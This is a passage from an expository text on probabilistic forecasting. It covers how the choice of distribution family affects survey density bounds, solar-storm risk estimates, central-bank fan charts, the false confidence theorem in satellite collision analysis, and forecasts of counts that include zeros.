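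As with the p-box for the running example, a respondent's answers put bounds on the mean even if the analyst assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. If the respondent gives a 20% probability to inflation between 0 and 2%, 60% to between 2 and 4%, and 20% to between 4 and 8%, the mean must lie between 2.0 and 4.4%. These bounds are often too wide to be useful, and at least one is infinite if the respondent gives any probability to an open-ended range.

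*Learning from Survey Density Forecasts* (Almuzara, Crump and colleagues, 2026) narrows the bounds by assuming that each respondent's density is smooth.

1. Divide the possible values of inflation into a grid of up to 1,000 points, and treat the probability at each point as an unknown.
2. Require the unknowns to be non-negative, to add up to 1, and to match the probability the respondent gave to each range.
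3. Set a limit on the density's fourth derivative, which is large where a curve bends and unbends abruptly.
4. Find the probabilities that give the lowest mean, and then those that give the highest.

The mean is a weighted sum of the unknowns, and each requirement limits another weighted sum of them. The search is therefore a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even with many unknowns. The smoothness limit prevents probability from piling up at the edges of the ranges, but it still allows densities that are lopsided or have several peaks. For the open-ended ranges, Almuzara and colleagues also assume that the tails fall away at least exponentially.

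The bounds depend on how smooth the density is required to be. Almuzara and colleagues fit a generalised beta and a skew-normal to each response and use the largest fourth derivative of the better fit as the limit. They also try the strictest limit that any density matching the answers can meet, which gives the tightest bounds. The first method does not assume that the density belongs to a named family, but it still takes its smoothness limit from one.

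They applied this to 140,942 responses from June 2013 to June 2024, after dropping those for which a parametric fit was not well defined, such as responses with all the probability in one range. In 65,423 of these, people gave some probability to an open-ended range. With the looser of the two limits, the smoothness assumption narrowed the bounds on the mean by more than 1.7 percentage points for the median response, and by more than 4.1 points for a quarter of responses.

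For one respondent, the generalised beta had a mean of 2.423%, just outside the bounds of 2.134% to 2.393%. Across the sample, the generalised-beta mean fell inside the looser bounds for 71.5% of responses and inside the tightest bounds for only 11.9%.

These figures don't show that the other fits were wrong. With no smoothness assumption, the bounds for that respondent run from 1.2 to 3.4%, so some density with a mean of 2.423% matches every answer. Any such density must be less smooth than the limit allows, but nobody knows how smooth the respondent's beliefs are. The 11.9% is especially weak evidence against the generalised beta, because the tightest bounds include only the smoothest densities that match the answers, and people have no reason to hold the smoothest beliefs possible.

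A mean outside the looser bounds does reveal a flaw when the generalised beta was the better-fitting of the two curves. The smoothness limit was then set from the generalised beta, so that curve must satisfy it. Its mean can fall outside the bounds only if the curve fails to reproduce the stated probabilities or breaks the assumption about the tails. Failing to reproduce the probabilities may not matter much if the respondent rounded them, and Almuzara and colleagues explain how to loosen the matching requirement to allow for rounding. The respondent's fitted mean was also only 0.03 percentage points above the upper bound, which would rarely affect a conclusion.

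The width of the bounds is better evidence that the family matters. The tightest bounds could still be 2.6 percentage points wide, so a respondent's answers don't always determine the mean, even under the strictest possible smoothness assumption.

### Professional forecasters

The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters also collects probabilities for ranges of inflation and economic growth. Economists have fitted normal, generalised beta and skewed Student-t curves to these answers, or spread the probability evenly within each range. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, object that these methods give one curve per forecaster without indicating how uncertain that curve is.

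Their own method treats each forecaster's belief as a mixture of two normal curves, which can be lopsided or have two peaks. It treats the reported probabilities as a noisy version of that belief, because people round their answers, often rounding small probabilities down to zero. It also assumes that forecasters come in types, such as confident or unsure, without fixing the number of types in advance. Answers from forecasters of the same type help to estimate each person's curve, which is useful when someone gave positive probability to only two or three ranges. The method produces a set of plausible curves for each forecaster.

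In the spring of 2019, a survey respondent (number 532) forecast US economic growth for 2020. The respondent gave some probability to the economy shrinking by 1 to 2%, more to it growing by 1 to 3%, and none to anything between −1% and 1%. The respondent may have expected either a recession or healthy growth and nothing in between, or may have rounded small probabilities to zero. If the gap was intended, a normal curve can't represent the forecast, because it has a single peak and no gaps.

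In late 2008, respondent 516 gave an 80% chance that inflation in 2009 would fall in the lowest range, which had no lower limit. The answer contains almost no information about how severe a deflation the respondent feared. Bassetti and colleagues' curves spread widely in that tail, whereas a standard fit produces one precise tail that the respondent never described.

The third forecaster, respondent 560, expected low inflation in 2009 but left a longer tail towards high values. In three of the four cases, the normal and generalised-beta curves did not match the stated probabilities and lay outside the set of plausible curves. The choice of method made little difference for respondent 584, because that forecaster had given unrounded probabilities to almost every range.

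When Bassetti and colleagues applied both methods to the surveys from 1982 to 2022, the generalised beta produced a similar pattern of rises and falls in uncertainty but a lower level throughout. The level matters because economists test for overconfidence by comparing forecasters' stated uncertainty with the size of their later errors. If the fitted family makes the stated uncertainty too small, forecasters will look more overconfident than they are. A post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, highlights overconfidence as a question on which the new method makes a difference. Bassetti and colleagues find that forecasters tend to be overconfident at horizons of about two years and underconfident at short horizons.

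The new method still needs assumptions. Bassetti and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions and with enough forecasters, it recovers how the reported probabilities vary across the group. But it can't determine how each forecaster spreads probability within a range, however many take part. The researchers therefore advise users to try other starting assumptions. Their own results hardly changed when they used three normal curves instead of two.

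The survey's ranges may also affect the results. The Philadelphia Fed changed the ranges for growth in 1992, 2009 and 2020. Bassetti and colleagues saw no obvious breaks in measured uncertainty in 1992 or 2009, and they attribute most of the jump in 2020 to the pandemic. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, find instead that changes in the width of the ranges cause breaks in measured uncertainty, and that most earlier research ignores them.

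### The chance of an extreme solar storm

Eruptions on the sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and damage power grids. Scientists often measure these storms by Dst, the average weakening of the magnetic field near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). The strongest storm since continuous records began in 1957 reached 589 nT in March 1989 and blacked out Québec. The usual estimate for the Carrington event of 1859 is 850 nT. To estimate the chance of another storm that strong, forecasters have to extend a curve well beyond the modern data.

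Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, fitted two distribution families to the same record. The power law gave a 10.3% chance of a Carrington-sized storm within ten years (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 18.7%), while the lognormal gave 3.0% (0.6 to 9.0%).

David Roodman found a much bigger difference in a 2015 analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy. He counted 373 storms above 100 nT between 1957 and 2014, or about 65 per decade. He compared a power law with the generalised Pareto, the family used for values above a high threshold.

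The generalised Pareto family includes both heavy-tailed power laws and the thinner-tailed exponential distribution. Suppose all storms exceed 100 nT and half exceed 200 nT. If their strengths follow an exponential distribution, the share of storms above a given level halves with every further 100 nT, so 12.5% exceed 400 nT and 0.8% exceed 800 nT. If they follow a power law, the share halves each time the level doubles, so 25% exceed 400 nT and 12.5% exceed 800 nT, which is 16 times the exponential share at 800 nT.

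In the Open Philanthropy analysis, the fitted power law gave each storm a 0.30% chance of reaching Carrington strength, and the generalised Pareto gave it 0.005%. With about 65 storms per decade, the chance of at least one such storm per decade is

1 − (1 − 0.0030)^65 ≈ 18% and 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^65 ≈ 0.3%.

Before rounding, Roodman's estimates were 17.6% (95% interval 9.4 to 31.8%) and 0.33% (interval 0 to 4.0%). Both came from the same 373 storms, yet they differed by a factor of more than 50, and their intervals didn't overlap. Each interval accounted for the uncertainty in estimating one family's parameters from a limited number of storms, but not for the possibility that the family was wrong.

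Roodman preferred the generalised Pareto because it fitted the storms above 300 nT better, while the power law predicted too many of them. He also thought that 0.33% looked a little low, because a Carrington-sized storm had happened in the 20 decades since the industrial revolution, and the chance of that at this rate was only about 7%.

Two years later, Roodman (2017) corrected the estimate in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, because the original calculation relied on statistical theory for large samples, although the record contains only a few very strong storms. In simulations, the 95% intervals from most of the usual methods contained the true value only 85 to 90% of the time. The corrected estimate was 0.70% per decade, with an interval of 0 to 11.6%. This interval overlaps the one from the power law, so the data are weaker evidence against the higher estimates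 than Roodman had first thought.

Estimates also differ within the same family. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* also used a lognormal and estimated 1.13 storms of at least 850 nT per century. If storms occur independently, that is about an 11% chance per decade, more than three times Riley and Love's lognormal figure. Riley and Love warn that their results depend on the definition of an extreme event, the data and the fitting technique as well as on the family.

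Even the storm strength to extrapolate to is uncertain. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2024), in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*, estimate a median of 964 nT with the most extreme reading from the Colaba observatory in India and 866 nT without it.

### Can the data choose the family?

With enough data, an analyst can at least rule out some families. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* found that a lognormal fitted the storm record better than a power law, and Roodman's comparison also disfavoured the power law. But *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities* (Love, 2019) fitted four other candidates, including the lognormal and the generalised Pareto. All four represented the data well, and tests of fit did not clearly show which was best. Most of the storms in such tests are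 moderate, so two families can fit them about equally well and still give different probabilities for storms that have hardly ever happened.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a 2024 forum post, used software to fit 111 families to the worst tenth of years for war deaths between 1400 and 2000. Under at least half of the families, the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone was zero or too small for the software to distinguish from zero. At the 95th percentile of the families, it was about 5%. The author rejects that figure because it would have given humanity almost no chance of surviving those six centuries. The software's measure of fit was less useful for excluding bad families, since it ranked the generalised Pareto above the ordinary Pareto even though a graph showed that the generalised version was much worse.

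Forecasters can test their choice of family more directly when outcomes arrive often. Allen and Morzuch (1995) fitted normal, gamma, Cauchy and Weibull distributions to daily peaks in electricity demand and checked the forecasts against later days. None was well calibrated, though the Weibull showed the most promise.

Allen and Morzuch also tried to avoid choosing a family by using Chebyshev's inequality. It states that for any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of landing more than k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². At two standard deviations the limit is 25%, whereas a normal curve gives 4.6%. The forecasts made this way had the worst calibration of all. The limit is the highest chance that any distribution allows, so a forecaster who states it as a probability will usually predict far too many extreme outcomes.

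## What "confidence" means after a family has been fitted

People might call the forecaster in the running example confident for four different reasons. The interval from 10 to 100 has a high nominal level of 90%. It might be narrower than other forecasters' intervals. A curve fitted to it might have a small standard deviation. Or the forecaster might trust the data and reasoning behind it.

These properties can change independently. Anyone can raise the level by widening the interval, without learning anything about the quantity. Trust in the model doesn't show up in the interval at all. Suppose the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the model is sound, and expects an unsound model's 90% intervals to contain only half of the outcomes. The chance that the interval contains the outcome is then

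0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

A forecaster who still writes "90%" has left out the doubt about the model. The solar-storm intervals left out the same kind of doubt.

With normal curves, the level, the width and the standard deviation are easy to confuse because any two determine the third. A 90% equal-tailed interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, and 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. If one normal forecast has a smaller standard deviation than another, its equal-tailed intervals are narrower at every level. "Confidence" can therefore be treated as a single quantity when comparing normal forecasts, but not when the forecasts come from different families.

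### Two standard deviations from one interval

The normal curve fitted to the running example has a standard deviation of 27.4. The lognormal's is larger:

40.4 × √(e^(0.700²) − 1) = 32.1.

| | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55 | 40.4 |
| Standard deviation | 27.4 | 32.1 |
| Within one standard deviation of the mean | 27.6 to 82.4 | 8.3 to 72.5 |
| Probability of that range | 68% | 85% |
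| Middle 50% | 36.5 to 73.5 | 19.7 to 50.7 |
| Middle 90% | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 |
| Middle 99% | −15 to 125 | 5 to 192 |

If one forecaster believes the normal and another the lognormal, it isn't clear which is more confident. The normal has the smaller standard deviation, but the lognormal has the narrower 50% interval, and their 90% intervals are identical. A reader who sees only the lognormal's mean and standard deviation and assumes a normal curve would calculate a 90% interval of −12 to 93.

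The standard deviation depends on squared distances from the mean, so rare, distant values strongly affect it. The top 5% of the probability accounts for more than half of the lognormal's variance and about a fifth of the normal's. The forecaster never said how that 5% is spread out, so the choice of family determines much of the standard deviation.

Central banks convert spreads into probabilities in this way. *Censored Density Forecasts* (Mitchell and Weale, 2022) describes several banks' methods. The US Federal Reserve emphasises a range of about 70%, close to the 68% that one standard deviation on each side of a forecast gives if the errors are normal. The European Central Bank has published ranges twice as wide as its mean absolute error and described them as 57.5% intervals. That percentage is correct for a normal distribution, where the mean absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations.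 For the lognormal in the running example, the same method gives a range containing 62% of the probability. The Reserve Bank of Australia avoids the problem by taking quantiles directly from its past errors.

Fitting a curve can even change the level that someone stated, as when a gamma curve turned one AI researcher's 90% into 99.98%.

### What readers infer from an interval

Readers also have to fill in a distribution when they see only an interval. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) tested how 200 psychology students do this, and 194 gave usable answers. Each student read about annual rainfall in four invented towns. For one town, the average was 30 inches and there was a 95% chance that a year's total would be within 12 inches of it. The intervals for the other three towns had levels of 90%, 75% and 60%. Rinne and Mazzocco chose the widths so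 that all four intervals implied nearly the same normal curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches.

The students then had less than 15 to 20 seconds to estimate the chance that next year's total would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The normal curve gives about 38%, 68% and 86%. Rinne and Mazzocco fitted three shapes to each set of answers: a normal curve, a flat (uniform) distribution, and a Student-t curve with a sharper peak than the normal. The table shows how often each shape fitted best.

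| Interval shown | Normal | Sharper peak | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, within 5 inches | 79 | 83 | 32 |
| 75%, within 7 inches | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90%, within 10 inches | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95%, within 12 inches | 38 | 62 | 94 |

So most readers didn't reliably infer a normal curve, and the stated level affected what they inferred. Given the 95% interval, a student with average maths skills put the chance of a total within 6 inches at 58%, ten points below what a normal curve gives. A forecaster who chooses a 95% interval to sound more certain may therefore make the quantity seem less certain. Even the students whose answers best fitted a normal curve made it too wide when given the 95% interval, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 inches.

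Students with high maths scores made smaller errors overall, but more than half of them gave answers closest to a flat distribution when they saw the 90% or 95% interval. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that these students fell back on simple proportion when their intuition failed. Having taken a statistics course made no detectable difference.

Rinne and Mazzocco recommend 75% intervals for general readers, but the better answers at moderate levels don't necessarily show a better sense of the bell shape. A student who scales the 60% interval in proportion to its width gets 72% for 6 inches, which happens to be close to the correct 68%. Scaling the 95% interval the same way gives 47.5%. The classification into shapes is also noisy, because each fit used only three answers and all three shapes usually fitted well.

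An answer of 58% is a mistake only if rainfall is normally distributed. The researchers chose rainfall because its distribution is roughly normal, but they didn't tell the students this, and the 95% interval alone is consistent with any probability up to 95% for the narrower range. If the shape of the distribution matters to a reader's decision, the forecaster can give a second interval so the reader doesn't have to guess.

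### The Bank of England's fan charts

From 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, which showed several intervals at once as shaded bands spreading out around a central path. Each shade stood for a stated share of the possible outcomes, and the whole fan was meant to contain 90% of them.

The Bank used a two-piece normal distribution, which joins halves of two normal curves at the mode, the most likely value. It has three parameters: the mode, an overall measure of uncertainty, and a skew that makes one side wider than the other. If the spreads below and above the mode m are σ₁ and σ₂, the density is proportional to

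exp[−(x − m)²/(2σ₁²)] below m and exp[−(x − m)²/(2σ₂²)] above it.

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with spreads of 1 point below it and 1.5 points above. The probability below the mode is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂), or 40%, and the mean is 2.4%. The shortest 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.5%, with a 4% chance of a lower rate and 6% of a higher one. Mitchell and Weale explain that the Bank's fan was also a shortest interval, so readers couldn't assume a 5% chance on each side.

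Mitchell and Weale also point out that the fan describes only the inner 90% of the distribution. Most researchers who evaluated the charts overlooked this and treated the two-piece normal as a complete forecast, including the tails. They call the Bank's actual forecast a censored density because it gives the shape of the middle and the total probability of the outer regions, but not how far out an outcome in those regions might be.

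Mitchell and Weale tested a compromise between a full parametric distribution and a set of intervals. They fitted skewed curves to past errors in GDP forecasts, using an algorithm that counts the outlying errors but ignores their size. The fitted parameters stayed much more stable through large shocks such as the pandemic than those of curves fitted to the size of every error. The resulting forecasts also outperformed the Bank's own.

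### Bernanke's verdict and the replies

In his independent review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, former Federal Reserve head Bernanke (2024) recommended eliminating the charts because they have "weak conceptual foundations", add little useful information beyond what the Bank could communicate more directly, and do not interest the public. Aikman and Barwell reproduce this recommendation in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from economists who follow the Bank. Bernanke also found the Bank's method of building the charts "uncomfortably ad hoc", because changes to the width and skew seemed to have little explicit basis in data.

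Kate Barker, who served on the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) from 2001 to 2010, gives some support to this in the collection. The Bank based the charts roughly on the previous ten years' forecast errors, and the committee then adjusted them. Barker took part in a decision to widen them during the financial crisis, but recalls that it never seemed appropriate to say that uncertainty had fallen. She thinks the charts in that form have probably outlived their usefulness. But she believes a differently constructed fan chart could show uncertainty about how known shocks will play out, which scenarios are less suited to.

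Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios instead. Charles Goodhart, another former committee member, replies that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is even more ad hoc. Richard Barwell argues that interest rates should depend on the average over all possible outcomes, which can't be worked out from a few scenarios. He would have spent more effort on calibrating the fan, partly because this forces the committee to think about the risks. David Aikman adds that anyone could check over a long period whether inflation fell inside the bands as often as the Bank had said it would. He sees no clear way to hold the Bank to account for its scenarios.

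If the objection is that the two-piece normal fits badly, the Bank can use another family, leave the tails unspecified or estimate quantiles directly. The complaint about ad hoc widths and skews would apply to any family, because it concerns the numbers that the committee put into the curve. Public indifference to the chart could persist even if every probability on it were right. Goodhart suspects that scenarios would meet the same indifference, because politicians and the media want a central forecast and would ignore whatever surrounded it.

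Evidence on the charts' accuracy is a stronger argument for changing the curve than for abandoning probabilities. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the GDP fans less so. Quantile regressions did better in some respects, especially in the tails. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, accepts that the charts relied heavily on judgement, but recommends combining scenarios with probability forecasts. A scenario can explain what one risk would do to the economy, while a distribution gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

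The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. It accepted that fan charts can in principle convey risks, but said they had not worked well with the public. In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and no central forecast. In *Central reservations*, a speech about that decision, Taylor recalls only one recent precedent, in May 2020, when a single "illustrative scenario" replaced both the central projection and the fan chart.

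Unless the Bank attaches probabilities to its scenarios, they have no nominal level, and nobody can later calculate their coverage. They may still help people understand what would lead the Bank to change interest rates. But a reader can't tell from three paths alone whether the Bank thinks there is a 2% or a 20% chance that inflation will be above all of them.

### When worse data make a collision look less likely

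Even a full distribution can make ignorance look like confidence. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) examines how analysts calculate the chance that two satellites will collide. In the usual calculation, noisier measurements of the satellites' positions can make a collision look less likely.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* uses a simplified version in which the encounter takes place on a flat plane. That paper treats the measurement errors as normal with a known spread. Suppose the error along each axis has a standard deviation of σ, and the satellites collide if the true distance between their centres is less than their combined radius, R. The analyst centres a normal curve on the measured position and adds up the probability inside the collision zone. If the measurements put the satellites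 exactly on a collision course, with an estimated distance of zero, the computed chance of a collision is

1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²)).

| Measurement error σ | Computed chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| Half the combined radius | 86% |
| Equal to the combined radius | 39% |
| Twice the combined radius | 12% |
| Ten times the combined radius | 0.5% |

The collision zone stays the same size while the normal curve spreads over a larger area, so less probability falls inside the zone. Analysts call this probability dilution. The probabilities of collision and no collision must add to 100%, so the last row also implies a 99.5% probability of no collision. If an operator moved a satellite only when the probability of a collision exceeded 1 in 10,000, no measurement could trigger a move once σ was more than about 71 times R.

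A precise measurement can give the same 0.5%. If σ is half of R and the estimated distance is 2.2 times R, the operator has good evidence that the satellites will miss. In the last row of the table, the operator hardly knows where the satellites are. The probability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but only the second operator has much to gain from measuring again.

### The false confidence theorem

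Balch, Martin and Ferson proved that this is one case of a general phenomenon. Suppose an analyst turns data into a probability distribution for a fixed unknown number, and the density has a maximum height. Then for any high probability, such as 99%, and any high frequency, such as 95% of possible data sets, there is a false statement about the number to which the analyst will give at least that probability at least that often.

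Because the density is bounded, we can make the probability inside a region around the true value as small as we like by shrinking the region. The distribution then gives nearly all its probability to the false statement that the value lies outside the region.

The weather station's 100 January nights gave a 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 35°F for the long-run average. If the analyst starts with a flat prior, which treats all averages as equally plausible, the distribution for the average is normal with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. No range 0.02°F wide can hold more than 1.3% of that distribution's probability. If the true average is 34°F, the analyst will therefore always assign a probability of at least 98.7% to the false statement that the average lies outside the range from 33.99 to 34.01°F.

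*No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) accepts that the false confidence theorem is trivial in one sense, since a statement can exclude the truth and almost nothing else, which makes it false but highly probable. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the existence of such statements is no reason for alarm. The problem is serious only when a false statement with a high probability matters to people, such as "the satellites will miss each other".

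Carmichael and Williams find the worst cases when analysts estimate several numbers and combine them with a formula other than a simple sum. In one example, the true averages of two quantities are 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio is 10. The analyst has 100 measurements of each, with a standard deviation of 1. In more than 80% of data sets, the analyst assigns a probability of at most 5% to a ratio between 6 and 14. The analyst can't distinguish the smaller average from zero with these data, so the ratio could be almost anything. The analyst should doubt that the ratio is near 10, but has no good evidence against it.

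### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can blame false confidence on the prior. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains that Bayesian probabilities are valid over repeated cases if the prior correctly describes how the true values vary from case to case. False confidence appears when the prior is wrong, and the theorem covers an extreme case of this, in which the true value is fixed. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) argues for a different approach but concedes that false confidence disappears if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

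Suppose satellites passing through some area really are equally likely to be anywhere within 100 combined radii of each other. Only 1 in 10,000 passes will end in a collision. If the data are nearly useless, the correct probability for any pass is close to 1 in 10,000. An operator who relies on it will be right about how often collisions happen but will miss nearly every collision. The Bayesian guarantee is an average over all passes, whereas the theorem covers only those in which the satellites really are on a collision course.

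This is a good defence of a prior based on actual traffic, but not of a flat prior chosen for convenience. In the satellite calculation, a flat prior makes every position in the plane equally plausible, which is a strong assumption about distance. The ring between 100 and 101 metres away has 201 times the area of the circle within 1 metre, so the prior makes the larger distance 201 times as likely. Maximum entropy had the same problem in the example of the factory's cubes. Gelman (2015), a prominent Bayesian, also objects that probabilities from priors meant to be uninformative "tend to be too strong".

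Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, keep a full curve but drop the prior. They simulate satellites that are 1.99 units apart with a combined radius of 2, so the satellites barely collide. In one case the measured distance is 5 and σ is 2.5. The flat prior gives a collision a probability of about 5%. Cunen and colleagues instead calculate how often satellites exactly 2 units apart would produce a measured distance of at least 5, and take the result, 22%, as their confidence in a collision. Their method gives more than 95% confidence of safety in only about 5% of the simulated data sets, however noisy the measurements.

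Their confidence isn't easy to use as a degree of belief, though. In the same example, the method assigns 13.5% confidence to a distance of exactly zero. If the measured distance were zero, it would assign 100% confidence to a collision, even if the data carried almost no information. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) points out that the point mass at zero also puts the method outside the theorem, which assumes a bounded density.

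Another solution is to stop requiring the two beliefs to add up to 100%. An analyst with poor data could then have little belief in a collision and little belief in safety, much as a p-box can leave a probability anywhere between two distant bounds. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* reports that some methods of this kind are immune to false confidence. Users of these methods still need a rule for deciding when to move a satellite.

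NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman warn in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that dilution can make the standard probability falsely reassuring when positions are very uncertain. They still conclude that operators should treat these probabilities like any others when deciding whether to act. They start from the assumption that a satellite should stay on course, and require evidence of danger before moving it. Cunen and colleagues describe this approach as using the calculation to find the passes most likely to be dangerous, without treating a low probability as a guarantee of safety.

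## Quantities that cannot be negative or must be whole numbers

The blogger Scott Alexander gave Bitcoin a 50% chance of going above $3,000 in 2019. In *Use Normal Predictions*, Refsgaard restates this as N(3000, 1500), so that a price of $10,000 would count against the forecast. But zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so the restated forecast gives about a 2% chance of a negative price. Refsgaard suggests three repairs.

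One fix is to give the normal distribution a different standard deviation on each side of $3,000. If the standard deviation is $1,000 below and $2,000 above (invented figures), with 50% of the probability still on each side, the chance of a negative price falls to 0.13%. That chance can't reach zero this way, and the density now drops by half at $3,000.

Another is to work with the logarithm of the price. Refsgaard imagines a 68% chance that the price changes by less than a factor of two, which makes one standard deviation a doubling or a halving. A price of $10,000 is then

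ln(10,000/3,000) / ln 2 = 1.74

standard deviations above the middle, compared with 4.67 for the original normal. Like any lognormal, this forecast rules out both negative prices and a price of exactly zero.

The most general fix is to forecast with any distribution and convert the result to a z-score afterwards. For example, a gamma with the same mean and standard deviation as the original normal has a CDF of 99.92% at $10,000. A standard normal reaches 99.92% at 3.15, so the z-score is 3.15, and the forecaster can pool it with z-scores from forecasts in other families.

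Counts are harder to repair because the outcome must also be a whole number, and zero is often one of the likeliest outcomes.

### Six distributions for one count

Suppose a shop expects to sell an average of 2 units of a product a day, with a standard deviation of 2. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts 16% of its probability below zero, and its 90% interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3.

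The negative binomial is a common family for counts that vary more than the Poisson allows. For a mean m and a variance v, its two parameters are p = m/v and r = mp/(1 − p). Here p = 2/4 = 0.5 and r = 2, which gives

Pr[X = k] = (k + 1) / 2^(k + 2).

The chances of selling 0, 1, 2 and 3 units are therefore 25%, 25%, 18.75% and 12.5%. The table compares this distribution with the normal and four other candidates.

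| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of exactly 0 | 90% equal-tailed interval | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 2 | None (16% below 0) | −1.3 to 5.3 | 0.1% |
| Normal cut off at zero | 2.58 | 1.59 | None | 0.3 to 5.5 | 0.2% |
| Gamma | 2 | 2 | None | 0.1 to 6.0 | 1.8% |
| Poisson | 2 | 1.41 | 14% | 0 to 5 | 0.1% |
| Negative binomial | 2 | 2 | 25% | 0 to 6 | 2.0% |
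| Zero-inflated Poisson | 2 | 2 | 37% | 0 to 6 | 0.8% |

The cut-off normal, which statisticians call a truncated normal, discards the 16% below zero and scales up the rest to total 100%. This raises the mean to

2 + 2 × 0.242/0.841 = 2.58,

where 0.242 is the height of the standard normal density one standard deviation from its centre and 0.841 is the probability that remains. A shop that ordered stock to match this mean would order 29% too much. Choosing a different starting curve doesn't solve the problem, because the standard deviation of a normal cut off at zero is always smaller than its mean.

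Truncation also produces a poor interval. If the negative binomial is right, zero occurs on a quarter of days, but the interval from 0.3 to 5.5 leaves it out and covers only 69% of outcomes. The gamma keeps the right mean and standard deviation, but its interval also leaves out zero and ends just below 6, so it covers the same 69%.

The Poisson distribution allows zeros, but its variance must equal its mean. Here that makes a day with 8 or more sales about 18 times less likely than under the negative binomial. The negative binomial's variance must exceed its mean, so it can't describe a product that sells one or two units every day.

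### Treating zeros separately

Some zeros have their own cause. As Ziel (2021) points out in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, a shop may record no sales because nobody wanted the product or because the shelf was empty. A zero-inflated model allows for both. With probability π the count is zero, and otherwise it follows an ordinary count distribution. For the shop, a Poisson with mean 3 and an extra one-third chance of zero gives the required mean and variance. The total chance of a day without sales is then

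1/3 + (2/3)e^(−3) = 37%,

compared with 25% for the negative binomial. So even among count distributions, the mean and standard deviation don't settle how often zero occurs. A hurdle model differs slightly, because one part of the model produces all the zeros and the other part only positive counts.

Croston's method, from 1972, also separates the two questions. It forecasts the average size of a sale, q, and the average number of periods between sales, r, then divides them to get average demand, q/r. *Count data and intermittent demand*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, explains why this average isn't enough to decide how much stock to hold. One unit every 10 weeks and ten units every 100 weeks both average 0.1 units a week, but a shop holding two units could usually fill the orders in the first pattern and never those in the second.

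### Logarithms and shares

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an analyst can't take logs of a sales record that contains days without sales. Analysts often add a small number c before taking the log. A reply in the forum thread *Produce non-negative prediction interval in fable with time series* recommends this but warns that it "doesn't quite solve the problem". Converting a forecast back to the original scale can still give values as low as −c. The choice of c also changes how unusual a zero looks. With c = 1, the distance from 0 to 1 on the log scale is 1.7 times the distance from 1 to 2. With c = 0.01, it is almost seven times as large, so a day without sales looks like an extreme event.

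For a share between 0 and 1, analysts often use a beta distribution or model the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), as normal. Neither is needed when the share is far from both limits. Refsgaard's forecast of Biden's vote share, N(54, 3), has a mean 18 standard deviations above zero. Near a limit, exact zeros are again a problem. If a firm makes ten deliveries a day and each independently has a 3% chance of being late, the share of late deliveries is exactly zero on 74% of days. A beta distribution gives zero no probability, and the logit of zero is undefined. The firm would do better to forecast the number of late deliveries out of ten.

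The normal is often a reasonable choice for larger counts too. *Count data and intermittent demand* compares Poisson sales with normal sales at average rates of 0.2 and 20 units a month. A normal curve with the Poisson's mean and variance has 33% of its probability below zero for the slow product, but only about 4 in a million for the fast one. According to the textbook, using the normal for fast-selling products makes the calculations easier and hardly changes the forecasts.

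### Clipping and rounding an interval

A forecaster who states only an interval has a much simpler repair, which is to remove the impossible values. Let S be the set of values that Y can take, and let I be any interval. Then

Pr[Y in I] = Pr[Y in I and in S] + Pr[Y in I but not in S],

and the last term is zero because Y is always in S. Removing negative or fractional values from the interval therefore can't change its coverage.

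For the shop, clipping at zero turns the interval −1.3 to 5.3 into 0 to 5.3, and dropping fractions leaves the whole numbers 0 to 5. If the negative binomial is right, all three versions cover 93.75% of outcomes. Clipping also improves the Winkler score by 1.3 for every outcome, because it shortens the interval without excluding any possible outcome.

Truncation spreads the 16% of the normal's probability that lies below zero over all the positive values, whereas clipping sets every negative outcome to zero and so moves that 16% to zero itself. Clipping therefore leaves every quantile above zero unchanged and raises the mean only to 2.17.

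The proof guarantees that clipping does no harm, but a clipped interval can still be bad. The gamma's interval runs from 0.1 to just under 6, so it contains only the whole numbers 1 to 5, and its coverage is 69% whether or not the forecaster removes the fractions. Rounding its ends to the nearest whole number gives 0 to 6, with 96.5% coverage. Unlike dropping fractions, this rounding can add possible outcomes to the interval or remove them.

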